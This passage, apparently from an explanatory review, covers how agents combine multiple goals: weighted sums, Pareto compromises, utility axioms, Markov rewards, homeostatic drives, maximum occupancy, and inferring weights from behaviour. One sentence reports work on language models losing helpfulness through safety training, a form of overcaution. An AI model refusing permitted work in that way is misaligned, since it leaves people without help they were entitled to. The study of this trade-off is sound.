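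Putting both goals on a common scale does not avoid this decision, and it can make the choice between two routes depend on a third that nobody would take. If the modeller divides each quantity by its largest value among the options, the fast route scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the careful route scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the careful route wins with the lower score. If the modeller then adds a third route that takes 40 minutes and breaks 20 items, the two breakages on the fast route count as only 0.1. The fast route's total falls to 0.7, and it beats the careful route, which still scores 1.

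In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2026), an agent controlled a simulated metal frame and had two goals of this kind, keeping vibration low and using little stiffness. Each goal was a distribution over its own channel of observations, so the sizes of the log-preferences in the two channels determined how the agent traded one goal against the other. The agent read vibration on a scale normalised separately for each pattern of movement it recognised, so one step on that scale could represent a different amount of physical vibration when the load on the frame changed.

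Torzoni and colleagues judged the agent by another formula, 1/(vibration × total stiffness), in which halving either quantity doubles the score. Over 50 runs, the active inference agent scored higher than three simpler versions. That ranking depends on how the formula weighs vibration against stiffness, as well as on how well each agent pursued its own goals.

Someone who doesn't know what the weights should be may still know what average result they want on each goal. Many distributions may have those averages. Dai and Du show that the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages, is the exponential of a weighted sum, and that the desired averages determine the weights. This makes the weights easier to choose, but the person still has to pick averages that can be achieved together.

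### Goals that pull apart

Take two bell-shaped goals for a quantity x, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their energies add up to

x²/2 + (x − 10)²/2 = (x − 5)² + 25

The total is 50 at either centre and 25 at the midpoint, 5, so the combined goal peaks there. But 5 is five standard deviations from both centres, where each goal's density is about 1/270,000 of its peak value. If x is a position along a road, and one person wants the sea at kilometre 0 and another wants the mountains at kilometre 10, kilometre 5 may please neither.

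The combined distribution does not show this conflict. Its standard deviation is 0.71, so it looks like a sharper goal than either of the originals. Two goals centred on 4.9 and 5.1 would produce the same distribution. The two cases differ in their lowest total energy, which is 25 for the distant goals and 0.01 for the close ones. Normalising removes this constant, but a modeller can detect the conflict by checking it beforehand.

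The compromise is also a consequence of the bell shape. If each energy were simply the distance from the centre, the total would be 10 everywhere between 0 and 10, and the agent would be indifferent among all those points. If each energy were the square root of the distance, the total would be 3.16 at either end and 4.47 in the middle, so the agent would move to one end or the other. A modeller who uses bell-shaped goals because they are mathematically convenient has therefore also decided that the agent should compromise.

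The same thing happens with energies learned from data. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) trained two energies on points clustered around different sets of centres. Samples from the sum fell on a ring of in-between locations, none of which was a centre for both energies. The "or" formula gave samples near both sets of centres, but more near one set because the two energies were normalised slightly differently.

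### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose an agent has two objectives and three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it. All three options here are Pareto-optimal.

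A weighted sum never picks (4, 4) when the other options are (10, 0) and (0, 10). With weights of w and 1 − w, the compromise scores 4 and the extremes score 10w and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extremes always scores 5 or more. If the compromise were (6, 6), it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph, a weighted sum never picks an option that lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

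How much the agent loses by this is debatable. Tossing a coin between the two extreme options gives an average of 5 on each objective, which is better than (4, 4), so an agent that faces the choice many times and cares only about the totals should alternate or toss a coin. But (4, 4) may be a reasonable choice for an agent that faces the decision only once, because the coin toss is certain to leave one objective with nothing.

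With a bell-shaped goal centred on (5, 5), the agent does choose the compromise. If the standard deviation is 1 on each objective, the energy is 1 for (4, 4) and 25 for each extreme option. But this goal also penalises results that are better than its centre. An option at (7, 7) would have an energy of 4, so the agent would choose (4, 4) over it even though (7, 7) is better on both objectives.

Amorese and colleagues avoid this problem in a robot that loads a dishwasher and must trade speed against the risk of dropping something fragile. The user describes the preferred trade-off as a bell-shaped goal over time and risk. The robot first uses its current estimates to find the Pareto-optimal plans, then uses the goal only to choose among them.

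### Strict priorities

People sometimes want one goal to take absolute priority over another. A finite penalty does not guarantee this. If breaking a safety rule subtracts 100 points and each delivered parcel adds 1, the agent will break the rule to deliver 101 extra parcels. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises the number of parcels needed to 1,001. When outcomes are uncertain, far fewer parcels are needed. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of breaking the rule subtracts 1 point on average, so the agent will take that risk for two extra parcels.

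A small weight on the less important goal can partly protect the more important one if the score for the less important goal has a maximum. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of AI agents that answer questions by searching for documents. The reward is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. The bonus cannot reverse the order of two answers whose quality differs by more than 0.25, but it can reverse the order of closer ones. For example, an answer of quality 0.4 with the full bonus scores 0.65, which beats an answer of quality 0.6 with no bonus.

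No amount of reward can outweigh an infinite penalty. Shah and colleagues impose such a penalty by multiplying the exponential of a route's total reward by 1 if the route avoids every forbidden tile and by 0 otherwise. This works only when the agent can be sure of avoiding those tiles, since otherwise every plan has infinite risk.

Their program also had to learn from 20 sampled routes which tiles were forbidden. It correctly marked the water, but it also marked some ordinary tiles because no traveller had happened to step on them. Avoidance alone does not show whether something is forbidden or just unattractive.

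Unlike an infinite penalty, a strict priority lets the agent rank plans by how likely they are to break the rule. But the agent would then give up any number of parcels to reduce that chance from two in a billion to one in a billion, which few people who say "safety first" would accept. Nearly every action slightly changes the chance of an accident, so the parcels would matter only when two plans were exactly equally safe.

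### The price of information

Sharpening a goal distribution makes an active inference agent less curious, as the comparison with reward maximisation showed. When the agent has several goals, raising the weight on one makes it less inclined to seek information, even information that would serve another.

Suppose the bird can gain 0.6 nats of information about where to shelter by giving up half a point of food. With a weight of 1 on food, the loss counts as 0.5, so the bird explores. With a weight of 2, the loss counts as 1, so it stays at its usual site. The modeller may have meant only to make food count for more relative to safety, but the change also makes the bird less willing to look for shelter.

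Adding a single weight on information does not fully solve this, because it can't preserve the bird's trade-offs with both food and safety. Once the weight on food has doubled, the bird gives up half a point of food for each nat of information instead of a whole point. Doubling the weight on information brings this back to a whole point, but the bird then also gives up twice as much safety for each nat.

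*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) also found that giving one of a simulated agent's bodily needs a stronger preference changed what the agent learned about its own bodily signals. The preferences played no part in the learning rule, but the agent concentrated on relieving that need and so experienced a narrower range of bodily states. Its beliefs about the states it rarely visited changed little.

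### Is the weighted sum too weak, or any single number?

Critics of single objectives claim both that a weighted sum cannot express everything people want and that no single number can. These claims are easy to confuse, but the example of (4, 4) supports only the first, because many formulas other than weighted sums also reduce each option to one number.

| Formula | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
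| Average of the scores | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Smaller score | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum of the square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Minus the energy of the bell-shaped goal | −25 | −25 | −1 |

The compromise ranks first under every formula except the average. The sum of square roots also weights the goals equally, but it rescales their scores first. So what a weighted sum can express depends on how the modeller measures each goal.

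When outcomes are uncertain, an objective function can give a number to each outcome or only to each plan. Consider the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) again, and an agent that cares about the smaller score. It could find the smaller score in each outcome and then average, which gives 0, or it could average each score and then take the smaller average, which gives 5. With the first method, the agent has a utility function, because it gives every outcome a number and maximises the expected value. The second method gives a number to each plan but not to each outcome. The risk in active inference also describes a whole plan, because it depends on the full distribution of predicted outcomes.

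### The case for one number

The main argument for a utility function is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about a person's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
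| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For example, if we set the utility of A to 1 and of C to 0, someone who finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C has a utility of 0.7 for B.

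A person can have any number of goals and still have a single utility function, as long as their preferences over the combined outcomes satisfy the axioms. The theorem does not require that function to be a weighted sum of the goals.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The members can stand for the separate goals of one agent. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the theorem for finitely many outcomes. It assumes that each member and the group have a utility function, and that if two lotteries have the same expected utility for every member, they also have the same expected utility for the group. The theorem does not determine the weights, which need not even be positive unless one adds a condition, such as that the group prefers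 whatever all its members prefer.

The condition about equal expected utilities excludes the compromise (4, 4). The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an expected utility of 5 for each goal, as does a certain (5, 5), so the group must be indifferent between the two options. With positive weights, (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) and therefore worse than the coin toss. Anyone who still wants (4, 4) has to reject the condition or deny that the scores measure utility.

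There are good reasons to reject Harsanyi's condition when goals depend on each other. Suppose an animal needs both food and water to survive. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether it gets both or neither. In another, the toss decides whether it gets only food or only water. Both lotteries give each need an even chance of being met, so Harsanyi's condition requires indifference between them. But the animal survives half the time in the first lottery and never in the second. A utility of 1 for having both and 0 for anything else satisfies all four axioms and describes a preference for the first lottery, but no weighted sum of separate utilities for food and water can describe that preference.

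David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a more ambitious claim for single objectives in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their view, one reward signal can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and a general solution to reward maximisation also covers special cases such as several objectives.

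Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They also object that weighted combinations miss compromises such as (4, 4). This objection is sound for weighted combinations, but not for a reward based on one of the other formulas in the table.

### Preferences that break the axioms

A strict priority for safety breaks continuity. Let A be a safe outcome with €2, B a safe outcome with €1 and C a disaster. A gamble between A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of disaster and better than B if it has none, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues point to a 1953 version of the theory by Melvin Hausner, which drops continuity and uses several dimensions of utility instead of one.

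Strict priorities can make it impossible to rank outcomes with a single number, even without gambles, as Vamplew and colleagues note. Suppose safety can take any value on a continuous scale, and money only breaks ties. At each level of safety, having €1 must get a higher number than having nothing, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no assignment of numbers works. The argument requires a continuous scale; with a finite list of certain outcomes, one can number them from worst to best.

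A limit on an average can violate the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose a driver wants the highest pay that keeps the average safety margin at zero or above. Job A pays 4 with a margin of 0, and job B pays 10 with a margin of −2. The driver prefers A because B violates the limit. If each job is mixed half and half with job C, which pays 0 with a margin of 4, the mixture with A pays 2 with a margin of 2, and the mixture with B pays 5 with a margin of 1. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the driver prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained objectives can fall outside expected-utility theory.

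Active inference can also violate independence. The agent described earlier, with a goal of 80% A and 20% B, prefers A to B but prefers the 80/20 gamble to getting A for certain. Independence requires it to prefer the certain A, because the gamble only replaces a 20% chance of A with a 20% chance of B. The KL divergence still ranks the agent's plans by a single number, but that number is not an expected utility.

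Completeness may fail when values are incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in law and a career in music. If they were indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the lawyer would make them choose law. If they still cannot choose, no utilities can represent their attitude to the two careers, because equal utilities would mean the extra money decided the choice, and unequal utilities would mean they had a preference from the start. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that does not assume completeness.

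Having to choose a career doesn't necessarily mean that the person ranks one above the other. Someone with no better reason to pick either may choose differently next time, in which case the choice doesn't reflect a ranking that a number could represent.

### What a reward for each step cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually also requires the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues showed that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures may shrink the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but never reverse it. If only the first four axioms hold, a suitable reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the agent's whole history.

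Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give tasks that no Markov reward can express. One amounts to an agent passing through two rooms and pressing one of two buttons in each, with the goal of pressing each button once. Suppose that "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" both earn the highest possible total, M. Their four rewards then add up to 2M. The same four rewards make up the totals for "1 then 1" and "2 then 2", so those totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any Markov reward that makes the two correct sequences best therefore makes the two wrong ones equally good. Letting the state include which button the agent pressed first solves the problem.

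Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, policies without randomness and a fixed discount on future rewards. Under these assumptions, they give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. When they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random for each of many small environments, nearly every environment had some sets that no reward could express.

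Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as several original objectives do only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. This rules out strict priorities among rewards, maximising the smallest of their totals, ranking policies by how many thresholds they meet, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another. Trivial cases are exceptions, such as when the same reward always has the smallest total.

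Their result is about ranking every policy. If a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, the designer can easily make it the best one by rewarding each action it would take with 1 and every other action with 0. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to put the imperfect ones in the right order.

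Some ways of combining goals can't be expressed as a reward, even one that depends on the agent's entire history. One example is maximising the smallest of the goals' average totals. With two goals, this rule prefers average totals of (1, 1) to (10, 0). If each option is mixed half and half with (0, 10), the averages become (0.5, 5.5) and (5, 5), and the preference reverses. The rule therefore breaks independence, the requirement that mixing two options equally with the same third option leaves the preference between them unchanged. Maximising expected total reward always meets that requirement.

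### Animals and designers

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it has produced have separate drives for food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Parts of the prefrontal cortex may represent different rewards in a common currency, but their relative values change, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single utility function, which could take hunger as an input and assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

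Their arguments about design do not depend on whether a single number exists. A designer who writes down one number has to settle every trade-off in advance and may get some wrong. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust quickly when priorities change, and can report which objective decided a choice. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It attributes part of the loss of helpfulness that can come with safety training to using a single reward, and recommends treating the objectives as a list. Separate objectives make conflicts easier to see, but the model can still give only one answer, so someone has to decide which trade-off it should make.

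## What can be done when fixed weights fail?

Someone has to settle the trade-off between conflicting goals, but a designer does not have to fix the weights in advance. The table compares four other approaches, each of which still requires a person to specify something.

| Approach | What a person has to specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the best compromises | Strict rules, the costs to measure, and a preferred combination of costs | A badly placed preference leads to a poor choice |
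| Let the weights follow need | A set point for each need, and how serious a deviation from it is | Many goals have no set point |
| Drop preferred outcomes | The available actions, and the states that count as death | The agent has no reason to do any particular task |
| Infer the weights from behaviour | What people might care about, and what they know about the world | Different wants and beliefs can explain the same behaviour |

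### Choosing among the best compromises

Amorese and colleagues separate the rules a robot must never break from the quantities it tries to minimise, which it can trade off against each other. The user writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In a simulation of a Mars rover, the rules were to collect a sample and then deposit it, and to wash before returning to base if the rover had driven through sand. The quantities to minimise were time and exposure to radiation. The robot knows where each action leads, but has to learn from experience how much time and radiation exposure each one involves.

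On each run of the task, the robot first searches for plans that obey the rules and keeps those that are Pareto-optimal under its current cost estimates. During this search, it treats unfamiliar actions as having lower costs than it estimates, so that it tries them. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, carries it out while measuring the costs, and updates its estimates with Bayes' rule.

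The user's goal distribution is a bell curve over the costs. If the user sets the curve for each cost separately, that cost contributes the following to a plan's expected energy:

[(predicted average − preferred value)² + predicted variance] / (2 × preferred variance)

A plan gets a higher penalty if its average cost is far from the preferred value or if its cost is hard to predict. From this penalty, the robot subtracts the information it expects to gain about the costs. The wider the goal distribution, the more this information influences the choice.

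The rover's user wanted runs of about 90 minutes with a radiation dose of 6 micrograys. On the third run, every plan the rover considered still went through sand, and washing afterwards took a long time in the sun. By run 35, the rover had roughly learned the best trade-offs and was trying a less preferred one to learn more. By run 150, it often chose the trade-off the user liked most.

Amorese and colleagues compared their active inference method for picking a plan with three others, all using the same planner. One picked at random from the Pareto-optimal plans, one used a weighted sum, and one, called TOPSIS, ranked plans by distances between their costs without requiring a preference. In 750 randomly generated grid worlds, they measured how far the chosen plans fell short of the true Pareto front and how accurately the robot had learned that front. With a goal distribution of moderate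 width, active inference tended to do better than the other methods on both measures. With a very wide one, it did about as well as random choice, and with a narrow one, it never properly learned part of the front. The results varied greatly between worlds. The advantage may come from the information term, which the other methods lacked but which could also be added to a weighted sum. Active inference was also slower, taking a median of 179 milliseconds to pick a plan, compared with less than 1 millisecond for the others.

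The researchers then used a real robot arm to load a dishwasher with a sturdy pitcher and a fragile glass jar. When unloading, the robot could place each item on a rack, which was quick, or dry it and put it on the floor. It calculated risk by summing the square of the jar's height above the ground over the time it held the jar. The user preferred slow, low-risk plans. After 500 simulated training runs, the robot put the pitcher on the rack and dried the jar, so it spent the extra time only on the item that could break.

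The user did not set any weights, but the widths of the bell curve have a similar effect. The variance was 400 for time and 2 for risk, so missing the preferred time by 20 units counted as much as missing the preferred risk by 1.4. An advantage is that the user describes results they can picture. Converting seconds to minutes also leaves the choice unchanged if the user converts the whole goal distribution.

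A user who asks for too little can still get a poor plan. Suppose they ask for 10 minutes and a risk of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. One plan takes 2 minutes with a risk of 9, and another takes 9 minutes with a risk of 8.9. Both are Pareto-optimal, because the slower plan is slightly safer. Their energies are 32.5 and 1.1, so the robot chooses the slower plan unless the faster one is far more informative, and it takes seven extra minutes to reduce the risk by 0.1. Asking for 2 minutes and a risk of 8 would have avoided this, but the user does not know beforehand what is achievable.

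The guarantee that the robot will obey the rules also depends on its model, in which every action has a known and certain result. The dishwashing rules did not mention dropping the jar. The robot accounted for that danger only through a cost based on the jar's height, so nothing ruled out a drop. Amorese and colleagues leave actions with uncertain results to future work.

### Letting the weights follow need

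Animals don't give food and water fixed weights, because their needs change. Homeostasis keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to desired levels, called set points. In *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016) describe a hierarchy of such controls. The simplest ones correct a deviation after it has occurred, while higher ones predict deviations and prevent them. Higher controls can also change the set points of lower ones. For example, the body may let blood pressure rise for a while so that the animal can fight or flee.

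Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine homeostasis with reinforcement learning. They define an animal's drive as the distance of its bodily state from the set points:

D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the bodily variables, and n and m determine how quickly the drive grows with each deviation. With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

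Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water, with n = 4 and m = 2. Its drive is √(4⁴ + 3⁴) = 18.36. One unit of food reduces the drive to √(3⁴ + 3⁴) = 12.73, so the reward is 5.63. The table shows how the rewards change as the animal eats and drinks.

| Shortage of food and water | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
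| 4 and 3 | 5.63 | 1.87 | Eat |
| 3 and 3 | 2.88 | 2.88 | Either |
| 3 and 2 (after drinking) | 4.19 | 0.79 | Eat |
| 2 and 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 | Either |

The animal switches between eating and drinking because satisfying one need makes the other relatively more urgent. With fixed weights of 1.1 for a unit of food and 1 for a unit of water, it would eat as long as food was available and never drink. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. The first unit of food is worth 5.63 to this animal, but would be worth 7 if it were equally hungry and not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with evidence that needs compete, such as the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

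This is still a single objective function, with hunger and thirst as inputs. Keramati and Gutkin also propose that the drive is equivalent to surprisal, with the probability of a bodily state proportional to exp(−D). An active inference agent with this goal distribution over bodily states would therefore switch between needs without anyone adjusting its weights. Fixed weights fail when a modeller scores eating and drinking directly instead of the bodily states they lead to.

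Rewarding a fall in drive works only if the animal discounts later rewards. Suppose its drive is 4 and can either fall straight to 0 or rise to 9 first. The direct path brings rewards of 4 and 0, and the detour brings −5 and 9, so both add up to 4. Without discounting, the animal would be indifferent between them, even though the detour might kill it. If each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier, the direct path is still worth 4 and the detour only 3.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, maximising these rewards is equivalent to minimising discounted deviations from the set points. An agent that minimised its total surprisal would avoid the detour even without discounting, because the time spent at 9 would add to the total.

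The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment the paper describes, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced their total deviation from normal temperature.

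Animals have to estimate how much an outcome will help them, and the estimate can be wrong. Thirsty animals in another experiment learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals make this estimate from taste and smell, which would explain why saccharin is rewarding although it has no calories. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the need for salt and its taste. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. Their simulated agent then keeps eating past its set point.

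A modeller using this theory still has to decide how many degrees of fever count as much as a given shortage of sugar. Rapid switching can be wasteful. If food and water are far apart, an agent that considers only the next mouthful might keep walking between them, so it needs to plan further ahead. It is also hard to say what the set point would be for a goal such as writing a good book.

*Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) offers a way to include goals that are not bodily needs. It proposes that the brain has two interacting hierarchies. A control hierarchy turns broad goals into narrower ones and finally into actions, while a motivational hierarchy sets the precision of each goal according to the situation. In the paper's example, a diner is deciding whether to have dessert. Hunger makes cake attractive, the belief "I'm on a diet" makes it less attractive,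 and the diner's birthday may override the diet.

Precision acts as a weight that changes with context. Suppose cake scores 2 for taste and 0 for the diet, and an apple scores 1 for taste and 2 for the diet. With a precision of 1 on both goals, the totals are 2 for cake and 3 for the apple, so the softmax probability of choosing cake is 0.27. If a birthday lowers the precision of the diet goal to 0.25, the apple's total falls to 1.5 and the probability of choosing cake rises to 0.62.

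Pezzulo and colleagues associate control with the outer side of the prefrontal cortex and motivation with its lower, inner part. Their simulation gives this proposal little support. It covers a single game, in which a player decides whether to accept a low offer or wait for a higher one, and they acknowledge that the game is not explicitly hierarchical. The proposal also moves part of the problem to a higher level, where something still has to determine how much a birthday should lower the precision of a diet.

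How well an agent protects its set points depends on its method as well as its goals. The usual method is to minimise free energy, which is the same as maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the desired observations. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) argues that maximising the probability itself serves homeostasis better. The two methods can favour different plans because the gap between the bound and the true value may vary from plan to plan. Suppose two plans have true log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.1. The bounds are then −1.5 and −1.3, so an agent that uses the bound chooses the worse plan. Maximising the probability itself would remove this error, but someone still has to specify which observations are desirable.

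### Doing without preferred outcomes

The maximum occupancy principle says that agents act to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this reverses the usual view that curiosity is a means of getting rewards. Under this principle, the paper explains, an agent seeks food because eating lets it stay alive and keep exploring.

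A small calculation shows why such an agent avoids death. Suppose it always has five possible actions, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. Choosing evenly among the actions gives an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, at each step. Over an endless life this adds up to 1.61/(1 − 0.99) = 161 nats. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future has an entropy of zero. A starving agent therefore looks for food even though it was given no preference for eating.

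In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared the two kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15 units up to a maximum of 30, and an agent with no energy died. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. The active inference agent's goal distribution gave every combination of position and energy the same probability, except that running out of energy had a probability of one in a million.

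The results depended on the inverse temperature of the softmax that the active inference agent used to choose actions. At 0.8, the agent chose fairly randomly and lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent. At 10, it nearly always chose the action with the lowest expected free energy.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at 0.8 | Active inference at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |
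| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | Almost none |

The main finding, that active inference agents stay near one food source, therefore applies to agents that choose fairly consistently. At an inverse temperature of 1 or less, active inference agents visited both sources in 80–85% of episodes. Staying near one source helped them survive. The agent with an inverse temperature of 10 lived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 at 0.5. The maximum occupancy agent had no set point, but its behaviour still followed its needs. It explored widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

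The active inference agent's curiosity helps to keep it in one place. Food at each source appeared or disappeared with a probability of 0.2 per step, so an agent standing at a source gained 0.50 nats of information per step, or 4 nats over eight steps. Walking to the other source took eight steps and provided at most 0.69 nats, all on arrival. The formula Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used also added 0.69 nats of ambiguity for each step away from a source, because the agent's readings were random when it wasn't at a source. If the goal distribution had also covered these readings, without favouring any of them, their entropy would have cancelled this penalty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in a world with many things to find out.

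The comparison at 0.8 also depends on the penalty for dying. The goal distribution implies that dying should add 1,382 to an agent's expected free energy, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which corresponds to a goal probability of 0.37 for death instead of one in a million. They chose 100 because active inference agents with that penalty both survived and explored. With 1,382, the agents lived much longer but covered less of the grid, so using 100 did not exaggerate the difference in exploration.

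A modeller using the maximum occupancy agent has to decide which actions count as different, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that the agent has no parameter to tune. Listing "stay" twice under two names would double the odds of staying put relative to any other action. The modeller also decides which states count as death, and how much the variety of states matters compared with the variety of actions (in this experiment, only actions counted). A larger drawback for a designer is that the agent does not pursue any task. A dishwashing robot of this kind would keep its battery charged but would have no reason to wash the dishes. Letting the agent learn preferences from experience may not help. In *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020), a simulated bird learned to prefer the signal that it was still in the game.

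### Inferring the weights from behaviour

People often find it easier to choose than to say how much each goal matters. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates those weights from their choices. Shah and colleagues extended it to groups whose members want different things but follow the same rules, such as drivers who prefer fast or scenic routes but must all obey the speed limit.

Their program receives a set of routes without being told who took which. It starts with a guess at the weights of each type of traveller and calculates how likely each type is to have taken each route. It then adjusts each type's weights to fit the routes that type probably took, and repeats both steps. As in a goal distribution, the program treats a route's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

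The program also tests whether treating unvisited places as forbidden makes the observed routes more probable. Suppose there are four equally attractive routes and 20 travellers use only three of them. If all four are allowed, each has a probability of 1/4. If the fourth is forbidden, the others have a probability of 1/3 each, and the log-probability of the data rises by 20 × ln(4/3), or 5.8. This is strong evidence, because 20 travellers would all avoid an allowed route by chance only 0.3% of the time. But if the unused route was one of 36 equally attractive ones, the rise is only 0.6, and 20 travellers would all miss it by chance 57% of the time.

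Forbidding an unvisited place never makes the data less probable, so the program needs a threshold for how much a rule must raise that probability before it is accepted. A low threshold produces false rules, like the ordinary tiles that Shah and colleagues' program marked as forbidden, while a high one misses real rules. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on whether it is worse to break a real rule or obey a false one.

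The method also assumes that each person chooses by a weighted sum, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions about people who like compromises. Suppose someone always chooses (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10). No positive weights make that choice the best, but weights of −1 on both goals do, because they give it a total of −8 and the other two −10. If the method allows negative weights, it will therefore infer that this person dislikes both goals. If it allows only weights of zero or more, the best fit is zero for both, which would mean that the person doesn't care about either. And if someone's weights change with their needs, the routes they take while hungry and while thirsty may look like the routes of two different people.

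Even without these complications, behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Shah and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Their assumption about route probabilities rules this out when people clearly favour some routes. That assumption does not help when people are mistaken about the world, because the method also assumes that both the observer and the travellers know where each action leads.

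Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between two levers that may give a prize. Ana believes that the left lever gives the prize 90% of the time and the right one 10%, and she values the prize at 1. Ben believes that the chances are 60% and 40%, and he values the prize at 4. The left lever is therefore better by (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.8 for Ana and by (0.6 − 0.4) × 4 = 0.8 for Ben. With the same softmax, both choose it 69% of the time, so observing more of their choices won't distinguish them. An observer who assumes that both know the true chances will misjudge how much at least one of them values the prize.

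An experimenter can separate wants from beliefs by changing one of them. If Ben learns that the chances are 90% and 10%, the left lever's advantage for him rises to 3.2 and he chooses it 96% of the time, while Ana's choices stay the same. Participants in the runway task are told the odds, which avoids the problem only if they believe them. Outside the laboratory, an observer seldom knows what people believe.

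Curiosity makes the inference harder still. An active inference agent may make a detour to read a cue for information, but a program that considers only rewards would infer that the agent likes the cue's location. To avoid this mistake, the program would have to estimate what the agent knows and how much it values learning more, as well as what it wants.

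## What has the theory given to artificial agents?

The discrete models of choice store an agent's knowledge in tables. These tables become unmanageable when the observations are camera images or the actions are forces on a robot's joints, so between 2019 and 2022 researchers replaced them with neural networks. Mazzaglia and colleagues survey these agents and explain how amortisation makes them computationally feasible. A network learns to turn an observation directly into a belief, so the agent doesn't have to solve a new inference problem at every step.

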